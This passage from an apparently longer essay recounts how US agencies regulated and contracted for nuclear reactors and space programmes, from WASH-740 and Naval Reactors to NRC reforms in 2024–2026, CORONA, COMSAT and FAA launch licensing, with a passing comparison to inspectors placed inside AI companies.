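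At the Joint Committee's request, the AEC had its Brookhaven laboratory estimate the damage a major reactor accident might do. The resulting report, WASH-740, published in March 1957, assumed that a reactor about 30 miles from a large city released half of its radioactive material in the worst weather. Such an accident might kill about 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause up to $7 billion in property losses. The experts thought it extremely unlikely, but they had no reliable way to calculate the odds.

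The Price–Anderson Act, passed that August, committed the government to $500 million of cover above the private insurance and limited total liability to the sum of the two, $560 million. The worst property loss estimated in WASH-740 was more than twelve times that limit. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed figure because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Walker and Wellock report that Anderson chose $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". He then attached his reforms to the same bill, and the AEC accepted them, despite disliking them, to get the insurance. Congress could impose conditions because the companies needed protection that only the government could supply, and this power depended little on the AEC's knowledge of reactors.

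In 1964 and 1965 Brookhaven revised the estimate for larger reactors and found that deaths could reach 45,000. The AEC did not publish this work. It released the papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

### The emergency cooling hearings, 1972–73

By the late 1960s the AEC's technical lead had narrowed, as companies were selling reactors much larger than any it had tested. Longstreth and colleagues report that the licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold during the decade while the staff grew by half, and that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970.

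Larger reactors created a new safety problem. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, that heat can melt the core. The AEC had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactive material. In 1967 a task force concluded that in the biggest plants a melted core might break through it. Protection now depended on emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to flood the core with water after a pipe break but had little experimental evidence behind them.

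Since the early 1960s, the AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but the project suffered from weak management and a change of design. The AEC also moved money from the project to its priority, the breeder reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for the main tests used an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break.

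The model differed from a real reactor in shape as well as size, so the result did not prove that the systems would fail. But the researchers had not predicted the result, which raised doubts about the methods that companies and the AEC used to predict a full-scale accident. The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee while it drafted temporary standards. The standards, issued in June 1971, in effect limited how hot reactors could run. When news of the tests spread, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, attacked the standards as vague, and the AEC agreed to public hearings.

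The hearings took 135 days between early 1972 and the summer of 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The most damaging witnesses came from the government's own laboratories. Specialists from Oak Ridge testified that the evidence did not justify the AEC's confidence, and engineers from the contractor that ran the Idaho tests described how headquarters controlled what they could report. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, had written to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked in full-scale experiments. He lost his post at the end of 1973, and in his memoirs he linked this partly to his views on safety. The final standards were somewhat stricter, for example lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

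When the Idaho test reactor simulated a large pipe break in December 1978, the core stayed cooler than calculated. The AEC had probably been right about the emergency cooling systems, but it had claimed to know this several years before it had the evidence.

The cooling dispute is good evidence for part of Buchanan's case. The state ran the experiments that exposed the problem, and its scientists knew enough to challenge both the manufacturers and their own employer. A regulator with no laboratories would have depended much more on the manufacturers' calculations. Yet the AEC also delayed the research, concealed the result and resisted its own scientists because it wanted reactors built. Its officials had the expertise to regulate well, but that expertise gave them no reason to put safety ahead of a programme they were responsible for promoting.

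### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office that ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, combined the same two duties with much more success. It developed the reactors for submarines and also decided whether they were safe. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from 1949 to 1982, holding one post in the Navy and another in the AEC and its successors. USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. By the Navy's account, no American naval reactor has had an accident that harmed people or the environment.

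Private companies did most of the building. Westinghouse and General Electric designed the reactors in two government-owned laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, and shipyards, most of them private, built the submarines around them. But Rickover's engineers had to approve the designs in detail. He chose these engineers himself, had them trained in reactor engineering and expected them to overrule contractors on technical grounds. He also placed representatives in the laboratories and shipyards who wrote to him directly, so he was likely to hear about a problem even if a manager played it down.

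He had the same control over the people who ran the reactors. He interviewed every officer who applied, and those he accepted spent about six months in classrooms and another six operating a reactor on land. His staff oversaw the testing of each new reactor, and he usually went on a ship's first sea trials. Examiners later boarded ships in service to test the crews.

| Question | Civilian power reactors in the 1960s | Naval reactors |
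|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Utilities, with federal research and some subsidies | The federal government |
| Who owned the reactors? | Mostly private utilities | The Navy |
| Who operated them? | Utility staff with AEC licences | Naval crews selected and trained under Rickover |
| Who understood the design? | Manufacturers; the AEC's laboratories and reviewers in part | The contractors and Rickover's own engineers |
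| Who could order changes? | The AEC, through licence conditions | Rickover's office, directly |

Rickover did not have to persuade anyone to invest. The Navy was the only customer, it would lose the ship if a reactor failed at sea, and it did not need reactors to produce electricity more cheaply than coal. He could also keep improving one general type of reactor, while the AEC was encouraging utilities to try several. Naval Reactors was an informed buyer because its engineers could reject a contractor's work and explain why.

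The naval reactor program's independence rested partly on Rickover's standing in Congress, which had stopped the Navy from retiring him in 1953. Secrecy also limited outside scrutiny. When the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing all 129 men aboard, investigators thought that a pipe outside the reactor system had probably failed first. The reactor then shut down, and the crew could not restart it in time to drive the boat to the surface. Rickover later changed the restart procedure.

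Civilian officials tried to copy the model. Rickover's office built Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 as the country's first large civilian nuclear power plant. The office kept a representative in the control room who could order a shutdown, which was possible because the AEC owned the reactor. In 1964 the AEC put Milton Shaw, who had worked for Rickover, in charge of civilian reactor development. Shaw demanded naval standards of quality from the laboratories, but he was also responsible for the breeder reactor, and the Idaho safety tests fell further behind under his management. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that his methods depended on one another and would not work if others borrowed only a few. To apply them all to civilian power, Congress would have had to give one office control over the designs, staff and budgets of dozens of private utilities, which is close to public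 ownership.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Three Mile Island

In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made a mockery of the new environmental law. The agency also had to abandon a waste site in Kansas that it had announced before doing a thorough geological survey, and the industry complained that licensing was slow. In 1974 Congress split the agency. The laboratories and the promotion of nuclear power went to what soon became the Department of Energy, and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC could still pay the national laboratories for research, so it had access to people who built reactors but was not responsible for the success of their projects.

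Splitting the agency did not immediately change how its staff thought. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The control panel did not clearly show this. The emergency cooling started correctly, but the operators cut it back to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation escaped. All the operators on duty when the accident began had served in the nuclear Navy, where crews learned never to let one of the reactor's tanks fill completely with water. They followed that rule at Three Mile Island, where it was the wrong thing to do.

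A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977. The operators there had recovered in time, and an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn its other customers. The NRC also had records of such failures, but it had no office responsible for reading them, and Walker and Wellock say that nobody had pulled them together or passed them on. The agency's experts had concentrated on large pipe breaks, the subject of the 1972 hearings, and paid less attention to small faults and human error.

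President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported that October. It blamed the plant's owner, the manufacturer and the NRC, and found that the main problems were with people and organisations more than equipment. Longstreth and colleagues quote its finding that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in important NRC offices. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the five NRC commissioners, but Carter kept all five and gave the chairman more power.

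After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating data, tightened operator training and expanded its resident inspector programme, which had begun shortly before. The expansion put at least two full-time inspectors at each site. They can go anywhere in the plant, attend meetings and watch the work, so they learn things that no company report would include. Evaluators placed inside AI companies would do a similar job. Inspectors may come to see the plant as its managers do, so the NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years.

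Utilities also created their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, because Three Mile Island had shown them that one company's accident could ruin them all. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, inspect a plant for about two weeks, and INPO then grades the plant confidentially. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how chief executives learned one another's grades at a private meeting, where a poor grade was humiliating, and how the grades affected insurance costs.

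INPO supplied expertise and peer pressure, but it could not close a plant, so it depended on the NRC's legal authority. It warned the owner of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then pressed the company's board to change its management. The two organizations still work closely, and INPO helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety.

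By the 1990s, utilities were complaining that NRC inspectors demanded more than the rules required, while in 1997 Congress's auditors faulted the agency for tolerating declining safety at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it based regulation more on measured risk. The NRC responded in 2000 with a system that grades problems by their importance for safety, and both the industry and a prominent critic praised it. American plants ran about 60 per cent of the time in the 1980s and more than 90 per cent by around 2000. The utilities were mainly responsible for this improvement, but it suggests that closer inspection had not prevented them from running their plants efficiently.

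### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Soviet state designed, owned and operated its reactors, so it had no private industry to learn from or defer to. After unit 4 at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, largely accepted this explanation at first but revised its view in a 1992 report, INSAG-7.

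The panel now put much more weight on the design. When cooling water in this type of reactor turned to steam, the power could rise. The control rods, which were meant to stop the reaction, could briefly increase it when they entered from their highest position, because their lower sections were made of graphite. Soviet specialists had observed that effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, three years before the accident. The designers informed other organisations, but nobody made the necessary changes, and the operators at Chernobyl had no adequate warning. INSAG-7 still criticised what the operators did, but it also found that the Soviet safety authorities lacked the independence and power to make the designers act.

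In Japan, private utilities owned the plants, and the main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, a commission of Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power, but the regulators did not insist on protection. In 1993 another official safety body had asked the utilities to draft the reasons why Japan need not plan for a long power failure.

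However, the Diet commission also found that Japan's regulators knew less than the companies and depended on them for technical judgement. The regulators therefore lacked both expertise and independence, so the effects of the two are harder to tell apart at Fukushima than at Chernobyl. But the regulators already had the warning they needed about the tsunami risk. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012.

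### The NRC since 2024

The ADVANCE Act became law in July 2024 with strong support from both parties. It lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors, gave the NRC more freedom to hire and required it to revise its mission to avoid limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new mission statement that includes "enabling" safe nuclear power. Congress had restored some of the old concern for the industry's growth to the regulator's purpose, though it did not tell the NRC to promote reactors.

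President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of holding back nuclear power by guarding against remote risks and told it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The order also set limits of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The NRC can charge applicants only up to a fixed amount, so a slow review costs the agency money.

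In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. No president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The next month Annie Caputo, a Republican whom Trump had first appointed, announced her resignation, citing her family. A nuclear consultant quoted in Kaufman's *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack on agency independence* (2025) believed that she had left over the agency's loss of independence. Another order that year put the NRC's rules under White House review. Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but object that the NRC can no longer show draft rules to the public for early comment.

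The agency's headcount also fell, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that defends the reforms, takes these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Nine in ten of those who left had resigned or retired, and by spring 2026 new hires outnumbered departures again. Most officials and outside parties told the GAO that they were not worried about safety. But according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the losses included many of the most experienced specialists, and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". Much of what a senior reviewer knows is tacit, so new recruits can't learn it from the files.

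Licensing has nevertheless become faster. Longstreth and colleagues report that the NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, a sodium-cooled fast reactor like Fermi 1, in 18 months, nine months early. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor of a more familiar kind, after 14 months. These results weaken the claim that fewer staff must mean slower work. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the reviews, which may not become clear until the plants have run for years. Crowell also pointed out that the NRC had been reviewing applications more or less one at a time, and he expected more difficulty when applications for several different technologies arrived together (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). The GAO (2026) still lists having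 enough knowledgeable licensing staff among the challenges that need the NRC's prompt attention.

Oversight of existing plants is shrinking too. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, March 2026) describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent but keep the resident inspectors. In November the NRC issued a rule narrowing the work of the ACRS, the committee that Congress put into law after the Fermi dispute. Members would concentrate on new or notable safety questions. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that they would also lose their regular review of the NRC's safety research and their power to recommend new rules and get a reply within 90 days. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.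 There is a good case for sparing experts routine reviews of familiar designs. The case for ending their review of the research seems weaker, because ACRS members were among the few people who complained as the Idaho cooling tests fell years behind.

The Department of Energy is also approving reactors again. Under a second order of May 2025, it chose companies to build test reactors at their own expense and authorised the reactors itself, without an NRC licence. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new small designs that had achieved a chain reaction by November 2026, five of them through the department's pilot programmes. Most of these were brief physics tests rather than power plants. Still, the same department selected the projects, had a presidential deadline of 4 July to meet and judged whether the reactors were safe to start, which put it in much the same position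 as the AEC in 1956.

The NRC remains responsible for commercial plants. In October 2026 it adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse data and analysis from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists fear the rule will weaken independent review. The NRC replied that its safety requirements stay the same and its staff will still do their own evaluations. Those evaluations will require staff to recognise when a result from a small test reactor does not apply to a larger commercial one.

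## Space, 1957–1984: contractors and the government's own engineers

The American government paid for most of the country's work in space, and companies carried out most of it, for about 25 years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Buchanan was referring to this arrangement when he spoke of the government "cutting the check". Agencies learned different things from paying for rockets. In the 1950s the Army designed missiles in its own laboratories, while the Air Force hired companies to build its missiles and another company to supervise the builders.

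### Two ways to buy a rocket

The Army's missile engineers worked at Huntsville, Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, who had led the design of the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany. They followed the practice of the Army's arsenals, where government employees designed weapons and built the first ones. When the Army invited bids for the Redstone missile, no company responded, and the Defense Department had to persuade Chrysler to take the job. According to *The Center in the Saturn Years*, a chapter in a history of the Huntsville centre, the Army's laboratories designed and built the first 17 Redstones and trained Chrysler's staff before handing over the work.

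Engineers who had built a missile knew roughly what one should cost. Karl Heimburg, the head of the test laboratory, recalled that companies would quote three times the proper price, and that Huntsville could respond by threatening to make the item itself. His colleagues could also write detailed specifications because they had already learned which parts were hard to make. These accounts come from people who were proud of their system, but Huntsville did have its own machine shops, which made it hard for companies to mislead it about costs.

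The Air Force took a different approach in 1954, when it put General Bernard Schriever in charge of an urgent programme to build Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, explains that the Air Force lacked the Army's technical depth, had no time to recruit engineers, and wanted to build up a private aerospace industry. So it hired separate companies for the main parts of the missile and a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, for systems engineering, which meant specifying the parts and making sure they worked together. Schriever's officers controlled the money and the schedule but relied heavily on Ramo-Wooldridge for technical judgement.

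Both methods produced working missiles. In late 1955 the Defense Department told each service to develop one with a range of about 1,500 miles. The Army's Jupiter made its first successful long flight in May 1957 and the Air Force's Thor in September, and the United States later deployed both in Europe. The government could therefore get a usable missile without employing its designers. But when a manufacturer claimed that a change was impossible, a Huntsville engineer could often judge the claim himself, while an Air Force officer usually had to ask Ramo-Wooldridge. The officers learned other skills, such as coordinating many contractors and tracking thousands of design changes.

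Ramo-Wooldridge could see other companies' designs because it supervised their work. The Air Force barred it from making parts for the missiles it supervised, but it was free to seek other work, and in 1958 it merged with Thompson Products, an aircraft parts manufacturer, to form the company later called TRW. Competitors complained that they were showing their secrets to a rival. In 1959 a House committee recommended giving the supervisory work to a non-profit body, and in 1960 the Air Force sponsored the Aerospace Corporation, which had no shareholders and manufactured nothing. This dealt with the commercial conflict of interest but left the expertise outside the government.

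### Apollo

NASA, the civilian space agency, opened in October 1958 with nearly 8,000 employees from the federal aeronautics laboratories. It soon added scientists from the Navy and, in 1960, most of von Braun's organisation, which became the Marshall Space Flight Center. By May 1961, when President Kennedy called for a Moon landing, NASA already had thousands of engineers used to doing technical work themselves. Most of the growth that followed took place in companies, according to figures from Kraemer in *Organizing for Exploration*.

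| | 1961 | 1963 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA budget (fiscal year) | $0.96 billion | $3.67 billion | $5.25 billion |
| NASA employees | 17,500 | 29,900 | 34,300 |
| People employed on NASA contracts | 57,000 | 218,400 | 376,700 |
| Contract workers per NASA employee | 3.3 | 7.3 | 11 |

Kraemer estimates that, throughout its history, NASA has spent 80 to 90 per cent of its budget on goods and services from the private sector. The agency's share of federal spending peaked at a little over 4 per cent in 1966.

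NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built the first stage of its early Saturn I rockets itself. The three-stage Saturn V, which went to the Moon, was too large a job, so NASA gave the stages to Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas. Wernher von Braun, Marshall's director, told a management convention in 1962 that his team had become "more than ever a managerial group", according to *Managing Saturn*, a chapter on how Marshall ran the programme. But he insisted on keeping some projects in-house so that his engineers could judge a contractor's work. Marshall also built full-scale prototypes of the Saturn V's first stage and worked out manufacturing methods for it.

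NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called its close supervision of companies "penetration". At times it stationed as much as a tenth of its workforce at contractors' plants, where its engineers watched the manufacturing and sometimes came to know more about it than the company's own managers. When Marshall took over the contract for Centaur, an upper-stage rocket, from the Air Force, it raised the number of people monitoring the work from 8 to 140. The first Centaur still exploded in flight in May 1962, and NASA moved the project to another of its centres later that year.

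NASA also needed the experience of Schriever's officers. In 1964 it put Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile, in charge of the Apollo programme, and the Air Force lent it 42 more officers that autumn. But NASA did not set up an equivalent of the Aerospace Corporation, because James Webb, its administrator, did not want to create an organisation that NASA would have to both judge and keep in business. NASA did hire Bellcomm, a profit-making company set up by AT&T, for systems analysis, and General Electric to help with testing and checkout. Levine points out that the government's job of evaluation was hard to separate from the companies' job of design, since NASA sometimes paid one company to inspect another's work.

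A European project had less success with a similar division of work. Britain, France and West Germany each built one stage of the Europa rocket under a joint organisation called ELDO, and the rocket failed again in 1969. *The Secret of Apollo*, a history of these management methods, describes how ELDO borrowed American techniques haphazardly and lacked the authority to apply them consistently. The participating governments had engineers and paid for the work, but ELDO could not coordinate the national teams.

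NASA had that authority and still failed badly in one case. In late 1965 Phillips led a review of North American, which was building both the Apollo spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage, and sent the company's president a harsh account of delays and poor workmanship. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in a North American spacecraft. The investigators criticised both the company and NASA, whose managers had accepted a test in pure oxygen, with flammable material in the cabin and a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. NASA's engineers had found many of the contractor's faults but had helped make the decisions that killed the crew, and no outside regulator had the power to stop the test. Congress then created a safety panel to advise NASA but did not give it power to halt a flight.

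Thorough testing was one reason the Saturn rockets did so well. It took about half of the programme's labour and materials. NASA cut back on testing in the 1970s, when its budget was much smaller, and by the early 1980s it had lost more than a third of its 1967 workforce. William Lucas, who directed Marshall for much of that period, called the reduction in testing one of NASA's most damaging mistakes. In 2003, the investigators of the *Columbia* accident again raised the agency's loss of engineering competence.

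### The Bell Report

In July 1961 Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the government's use of research contractors. He wanted to know how agencies should choose between contractors and their own staff, how they could keep the ability to check contractors' work and do some of it themselves, and how to control costs, including contractors' salaries. Bell worked with the heads of the Defense Department, NASA, the AEC, the Civil Service Commission and the National Science Foundation, and with Kennedy's science adviser. Their staff sent questionnaires to government agencies, laboratories, universities and contractors, and interviewed people at 28 sites. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development*, usually called the Bell Report, was finished in April 1962.

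Federal research spending had risen from about $100 million a year before the Second World War to an expected $12.4 billion in fiscal 1963, and organisations outside the government did about 80 per cent of the work. Some companies sold almost entirely to the government. In 1958 military sales made up 99.2 per cent of the Martin Company's business and 5 per cent of General Motors'. Bell's group asked in what sense a company like Martin was engaged in free enterprise, but did not answer because its members thought the mix of public and private work served the country well.

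Bell and his colleagues wanted heavy contracting to continue, but they insisted that full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress decide what work would be done, when, by whom and at what cost, supervise it, and evaluate the results. The group thought that in recent years some agencies, particularly the Defense Department, had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees exercise these functions.

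A rule about which official signs a decision does little if that official cannot understand the decision. The Bureau of the Budget therefore called for enough competence inside the government that "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". It also warned that an agency could make many contracts that were each sensible but together eroded its ability to manage its own programme. It thought the government would probably need its own capability for some tasks, including regulation. Much of this agrees with Buchanan's view that doing the work helps a government understand it, but the Bureau did not think the state had to do most of the work.

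The group had no doubt that contracting had damaged the government's own laboratories. It reported that contractors could offer better pay and equipment, and that agencies often gave them the more interesting assignments and left routine work for federal staff. Government scientists also had to evaluate the growing number of contractors and train some of their employees, usually without extra help, which left less time for research. A contractor's scientist could often take an idea straight to senior officials, while a government scientist had to go through several layers of management. Agencies that could hire contractors also had less reason to fix their own laboratories.

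The group wrote that for at least ten years the government had failed to attract or keep its share of the best new graduates, experienced missile engineers and senior laboratory directors, largely because it paid less than private employers. These findings rest mostly on officials' judgement, and the published report contains no test of whether the laboratories' work had worsened. But the people who signed it ran the agencies that awarded most of the contracts, so they had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

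Bell's group recommended paying federal scientists and engineers about as much as private employers paid for similar work. The group put at least as much weight on the work itself. Each department would make a senior official responsible for giving its laboratories assignments that would attract first-rate people. Laboratory directors would get more control over staff and budgets, including some money for projects of their own choice. They would also get a few large assignments instead of many small ones. Technical staff would return to university for about one academic year in ten.

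Bell's group also wanted the government to be a "sophisticated buyer", meaning roughly an informed one. Agencies often invited companies to propose a new missile before deciding what it should do, so each company spent its best engineers' time on an elaborate proposal and usually passed the cost on to the government. The group recommended doing feasibility studies first. It also wanted fewer contracts that repaid all of a company's costs and added a fixed fee, because they gave the company little reason to save money.

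Kennedy approved the report and sent it to the agencies for action. In his covering message to Congress, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) urged pay reform in that session. Congress responded in October with the Federal Salary Reform Act, which adopted the principle of comparable pay and removed a quota on senior posts for scientists and engineers, though it only partly closed the pay gap. The Defense Department and NASA made more use of contracts that rewarded good performance, and in 1963 the government issued guidelines on conflicts of interest.

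Levine calls the report a catalyst for changes already under way. The Defense Department had revised its contract rules a month before the report appeared, and in Levine's view the text did not go beyond what NASA already did. Webb, who signed it, later said he had made sure it could include the points he considered important. NASA cited the report when it asked Congress for a new Electronics Research Center, but closed the centre in 1970. Kraemer doubts that the recommendations had much effect, because NASA's staff were still arguing about contracting out decades later. The evidence indicates that Congress and the agencies changed pay scales and contract terms fairly quickly but had more trouble keeping enough interesting work inside the government.

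### RAND

The Bureau of the Budget distinguished the Aerospace Corporation, which supervised engineering for the Air Force, from RAND, which studied broader questions of policy and strategy. RAND began in 1946 as a research project at Douglas Aircraft, paid for by the Army Air Forces. Douglas worried that it might lose aircraft orders because of the connection, and other manufacturers did not want to share information with a competitor's research staff. In 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Air Force still provided most of its money but let its staff choose many of their own research topics.

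In the early 1950s the Air Force asked RAND where to put its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues instead asked how the bombers would survive a surprise attack. They calculated that a fairly small number of Soviet atomic bombs could destroy much of the force on the ground, and recommended keeping the aircraft in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The Air Force eventually adopted much of this advice. Its officers knew far more about operating the bombers, but analysts outside the chain of command were in a better position to challenge the plan.

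RAND also supplied people to the government. In 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, made the RAND economist Charles Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller, and Hitch brought in Alain Enthoven, another former RAND analyst. They used RAND's methods to compare the costs and effects of weapons the armed services wanted. This made the civilian leadership better informed, although many officers thought the analysts gave too little weight to military experience.

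Bell's group thought that RAND should be free to work for several clients, since control by one agency could limit its objectivity, but that the Aerospace Corporation was most useful, at least for the time being, as the agent of a single client. An analyst who can find other clients can more easily tell the Air Force that it is wrong, but he may know less about its daily problems. Bell's group also noted that even a non-profit corporation has an interest in keeping its contracts.

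### CORONA

In February 1958 President Eisenhower approved CORONA, a secret satellite programme to photograph the Soviet Union. The CIA and the Air Force ran it together. Lockheed assembled the spacecraft, and a small company called Itek supplied the camera. Eastman Kodak made the film, and General Electric built the capsule that returned the film to Earth. The Air Force launched the satellites and sent aircraft to catch the capsules in mid-air as they came down by parachute. Officials told the public that the flights, under the name Discoverer, were for scientific and engineering research.

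A dozen CORONA missions failed before a Navy helicopter picked up a capsule from the sea in August 1960. A week later an Air Force aircraft caught the next one in mid-air, and its film covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier flights of the U-2 spy plane. Kennedy had warned during the 1960 campaign that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but in September 1961 the intelligence agencies, relying largely on CORONA, estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. By its last flight in 1972, CORONA had returned more than 800,000 photographs.

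The companies knew more than the CIA about how to build the camera. But the government's own photo interpreters examined the film, so they could tell whether the camera was good enough and what needed to improve. At first they could make out objects no smaller than about 12 metres across, and later they could make out objects of about 2 metres. An agency can be an informed buyer of a product it can't make, as long as its staff use the product constantly and know what they need from it.

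Secrecy let the CIA award contracts quickly, without open competition, and keep going through a long run of failures that might have ended a public programme. It also meant that few members of Congress and almost no independent scientists could ask whether the programme was well run. The CIA and the Air Force argued for years over which should direct the contractors. The government did not declassify the photographs until 1995.

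### COMSAT and Intelsat

Communications satellites had an immediate commercial use, although Buchanan and Collins argue that spaceflight had none. Their claim is true of the Moon landings. AT&T paid for its own satellite, Telstar, and paid NASA to launch it in July 1962. The company wanted to extend its telephone business into space, but the Kennedy administration did not want it to control the whole satellite system.

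The Communications Satellite Act, which Kennedy signed that August, created a private corporation, COMSAT, to own and run the American part of an international system. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy up to half of the shares, and the public could buy the rest. The communications companies elected six of the 15 directors, the public shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. A group of senators led by Estes Kefauver and Wayne Morse objected that taxpayers had funded much of the research and that Congress was giving the results to a private monopoly. They filibustered until the Senate voted to cut off a debate for the first time since 1927.

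COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964. AT&T became the largest shareholder, with about 29 per cent. In April 1965 NASA launched COMSAT's first satellite, Early Bird, which Hughes Aircraft had built from a design it had developed partly under NASA contracts. COMSAT also represented the United States in Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964, and managed the consortium's satellites. COMSAT began with about 61 per cent of Intelsat's ownership and votes, which other countries resented, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 reduced American control. In November 1984 President Reagan decided that other American companies could compete with Intelsat.

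The act gave the government two ways to influence COMSAT. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, but they had no special powers and the other twelve could outvote them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which already regulated telephone companies, had more authority. It could review COMSAT's charges, and COMSAT needed its approval for ground stations and changes to the satellite system. The FCC had never built a satellite, so Congress told NASA, which had, to advise it on technical matters.

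NASA's advice could not settle every question, however. The FCC opened an inquiry into COMSAT's charges in 1965 but did not rule that they were too high until December 1975. The dispute was largely about how much profit the shareholders deserved for the risk they had taken, a question more for accountants, economists and lawyers than for rocket engineers.

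## Space since 1984: the government as customer

AT&T bought Telstar's launch from NASA in 1962 because no American company sold launches, and twenty years later that had hardly changed. Companies built the rockets, but NASA and the Air Force bought and launched them, and NASA sold space on its rockets and the space shuttle to satellite owners. Since 1984 the government has gradually stopped directing this work, and it now pays companies to carry cargo, astronauts and military satellites on rockets that the companies own.

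### Licensing private launches

In 1982 a Houston company, Space Services, launched a small privately financed rocket from the Texas coast. No single agency was responsible for private launches, so the company needed approval from several, including the State Department, which treated the flight as an export of arms. Congress replaced these approvals with one licence in the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. The Department of Transportation issued the licences at first, and its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over in 1995. Few companies applied in the early years because NASA was selling shuttle flights below cost. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, President Reagan barred the shuttle from most commercial launches, and the first licensed launch to orbit followed in 1989.

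An applicant must show that its launch will not endanger the public, property, national security or foreign policy. To assess public safety, the applicant estimates the chance that debris, blast or toxic gas will kill or seriously injure each person in the area, and adds these chances together. The FAA limits the total to one expected casualty in 10,000 launches, and the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million. FAA staff check the applicant's methods and data.

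The FAA had never built a rocket. Its rules drew heavily on the practice of the Air Force, which ran the main launch sites and had spent decades protecting people near them. According to the FAA, no licensed launch had killed or seriously injured a member of the public as of 2024. This partly supports Buchanan's argument, because the knowledge came from a part of the state that had launched rockets. But the FAA could use that knowledge without building rockets itself.

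Congress also told the regulator both to protect the public and to promote the launch industry. In 1988 Congress added an insurance scheme much like the one the Price–Anderson Act created for reactors. A launch company insures itself against claims from the public, up to $500 million, and the government promises to ask Congress for money to cover a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation.

### The *Columbia* board

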